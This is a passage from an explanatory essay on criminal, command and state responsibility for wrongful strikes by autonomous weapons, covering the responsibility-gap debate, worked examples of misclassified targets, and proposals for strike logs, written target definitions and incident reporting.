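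The law is also unsettled on whether failing to stop an attack is a crime. In Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, a weapon programmed to attack a tank targets a bus full of civilians. A supervisor might see this and not press the abort button. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that a person seems able to commit a crime by doing nothing only if the crime is defined by a result, such as death. The Protocol's definition requires such a result but the Rome Statute's does not, and the countries that negotiated the Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions.

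No court had tried anyone for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting when Bo wrote in 2025.

### Commanders and states

Command responsibility makes superiors answer for crimes that their subordinates commit. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are criminally responsible if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to act properly. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, so command responsibility seems a natural way to hold commanders responsible for wrong strikes by autonomous weapons.

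Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Heller reports that nearly all scholars think a machine can't be that subordinate, since it can't have a guilty mind. If the human operator made an honest mistake, no crime has occurred that the commander could have prevented or punished. A commander who personally ordered the attack may still be guilty, but prosecutors have to prove the commander's own intent or, where the law allows it, recklessness.

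A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation. This does not require individual intent. Conduct includes failures to act, such as failing to carry out an adequate legal review of a weapon before fielding it. A private developer's conduct is attributable to the state only if the developer acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state adopts the conduct as its own. But the state must still review the weapons it buys. Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* stresses that a state can be responsible alongside individuals.

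State responsibility still requires a breach of the law, so a state whose forces took every feasible precaution but hit a bus anyway may owe the victims nothing. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Bo quotes, says the law of war "has a built-in accountability gap". She has proposed that states should pay for civilian harm even when the attack was lawful.

### The responsibility-gap argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a gap in responsibility, and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. A simplified version has four premises:

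1. Using a weapon is wrong unless someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. Only individual people can answer for those deaths, since blaming or punishing a machine makes no sense.
3. People can justly answer for a death only if they could have foreseen and controlled what caused it.
4. A weapon that learns will cause some deaths that nobody could have foreseen or controlled.

Sparrow argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for some of the deaths caused by future autonomous weapons, and that using such weapons would be wrong. He thought the weapons of the time were still comparable to other long-range weapons.

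One reply denies premise 3 and holds commanders responsible for the weapons they release. On this view, a commander who knows that a weapon will sometimes make mistakes accepts responsibility for them, including those that nobody could have predicted individually. Military doctrine lends this some support. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which says that every commander has authority, responsibility and accountability. Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* similarly argues for "imputed accountability", which would keep people answerable for lethal force at all times.

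The reply is convincing if answering for a death means explaining it, compensating the family or losing a command, but much less so if it means prison, because it is unfair to punish someone for a death they could not have foreseen. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) is closer to premise 3, arguing that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control.

Those who reply that states can be liable reject premise 2. A state can pay compensation and withdraw a weapon even if no individual is to blame. This gives victims some redress, but it may do little to deter a careless officer unless the state also disciplines its own people.

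Heller's main reply concerns premise 1. He accepts that some errors will have no culprit but says the same is true of soldiers. A soldier who honestly mistakes a Red Cross ambulance for a tank is not a war criminal, even if the mistake was grossly negligent. If every death needed a culprit, human soldiers could not fight either. Heller also limits premise 4, since an operator who keeps using a weapon after it has behaved unpredictably can't claim to be surprised. McFarland's *Accountability* (2020) also rejects the claim that autonomy creates a gap. According to a Reuters report published by ThePrint, Russia and the United States think existing law is enough, while other governments want new rules to close the gaps.

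Heller is right that the argument proves too much if premise 1 has no exceptions. He thinks the question is whether autonomous weapons will make errors that no one is accountable for more often than soldiers do. But the number of attacks also matters, because a weapon with half the soldiers' error rate would make twice as many errors if it carried out four times as many attacks.

Bo objects that nobody can make Heller's comparison, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and human errors are hard to separate from machine errors. Bo also argues against treating the existing gap as inevitable. Better records could supply the missing statistics for tanks, but for a vague category, people would first have to agree on what counts as an error.

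### A bus hit as a "tank"

Suppose a weapon whose target category is "tank" destroys a bus. The bus is clearly not a tank, so an investigator can immediately record an error and look for its cause.

The weapon's log shows a score of 0.83 for "tank" and a threshold of 0.8. When engineers run the stored images through the software again, they find that it gives this make of bus high "tank" scores in images taken from above. The training data contains no such images. The test report mentions the problem, and the manual instructs users to keep the weapon away from bus routes.

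The investigator can now ask who read the manual. A commander who knew about the warning and still launched the weapon over a bus route may have been reckless. If the testers had discovered the fault but left it out of their report, the investigator would turn to them. If nobody could reasonably have discovered the fault, the strike was an accident, but the developers can still correct it and the army can warn other users.

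A clear target category doesn't ensure that the public learns who was responsible for a wrong strike. Everyone agrees that the building in Minab was a school, but the Pentagon had not released its inquiry into the strike by late November.

### A man hit as a "fighter"

Suppose another weapon has the target category "fighter" and kills a man carrying a rifle beside a road. The log again shows a score of 0.83 and a threshold of 0.8. The man's family says he guarded a warehouse. According to an intelligence file, he belonged to an armed group and organised its food supplies.

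Even if both accounts are true, the investigator may not be able to tell whether the weapon made an error. The man was a civilian under the ICRC's definition of membership but a fighter under some governments' broader one. If nobody wrote down which definition the weapon was supposed to follow, the investigator has no agreed standard for checking its label. The log shows only that the man resembled the people the developers had labelled as fighters.

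This problem comes from vagueness, and a broad category need not be vague. People can nearly always agree on what counts as "any vehicle", for example. The problem also differs from missing evidence. If the category were "person carrying ammunition", there would be a fact about whether the man's bag held any, even if the explosion had destroyed the bag.

The vague category also spreads responsibility over more judgements. In the bus case, the people who labelled the training images had little discretion. With "fighter", an official decided roughly what the word meant, analysts decided which men in old files were examples, and an officer decided how closely a new person had to resemble them. Each can defend their decision as reasonable, and the commander can point out that the weapon worked as approved. A prosecutor would have to prove that one of them knew that the man, or people like him,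 might be civilians under a definition none of them had written down.

Investigators may then blame whoever was closest to the strike, because an operator who pressed "launch" is easier to identify than an official who approved a vague definition two years earlier. Bo describes studies of aviation accidents in which blame stayed with pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

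Finally, errors go uncounted. Suppose the weapon kills 100 people, 30 of whom were not fighters under the definition a court would eventually apply. If investigators record an error only when they have clear proof, and they find that proof in six of the 30 cases, the official error rate will be 6% instead of 30%.

A commander who later reads that low figure and launches the weapon in good faith has a strong defence, because the commander did not know the risk was 30%. If developers add the other 24 to the training data as confirmed fighters, the software will learn to select more people like them. Mistaken strikes on buses can also go unreported, but anyone who visits the site can still recognise a burnt-out bus.

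### Logs, definitions, owners and reports

A useful log of a strike would record the sensor images, the scores, the threshold, the software version and who chose the settings. SIPRI quotes Britain's view that automatic recording could improve accountability by providing better evidence. The log may not show why a classifier gave a high score, but investigators can rerun the software on altered images to find out which details affected the score. Weapons that explode on impact would need to send their data before then, which is difficult without a radio link. Outside investigators also usually depend on the state to share the log.

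Before a weapon is ready for use, officials could write down what the category includes, what evidence is needed to put a target in it and how to treat borderline cases such as cooks and guards. Even a short list of target types can help explain a strike. After the Zaporizhzhia strike, Ukrainian officials reported finding readable code that pointed to a human decision to attack propane tanks rather than a recognition error.

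To test whether a definition is clear enough, two analysts could separately label the same 100 people as fighters or civilians. If they disagree on 20 of them, one analyst must be wrong in each case, so their average error rate is at least 10%. It could be much higher, because both may be wrong about some of the people they agree on.

An armed force could make one officer responsible for each target category. That officer would need the power to change the definition, raise the threshold for a strike or withdraw the weapon, because otherwise they would take the blame for errors they could not prevent. Every suspected error would go to that officer, so they could not later claim ignorance of a repeated problem.

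Incident reports would need to count all strikes, including those with no known error, and to allow "undetermined" as a result. In the example with 100 deaths, investigators might confirm 50 fighters and six errors and leave 44 cases undetermined. They could then say only that the error rate was between 6% and 50%, and commanders would see how little they know. Investigating a random sample of strikes would also catch errors that nobody had complained about.

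Few of these measures are compulsory. The Geneva Conventions require states to search for and prosecute people suspected of the gravest war crimes and to suppress other violations, but SIPRI finds no universal guidelines for the investigations. Some armed forces routinely assess every strike. Several states, including France, Germany and the United States, have called for procedures to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The pending US Senate defence bill would require selection records and a database of failures.

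The December 2025 draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems says that states "must" ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command, but only that they "should" provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training. Neither provision is binding yet. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group's new mandate includes recommending whether the resulting instrument should become a binding protocol.
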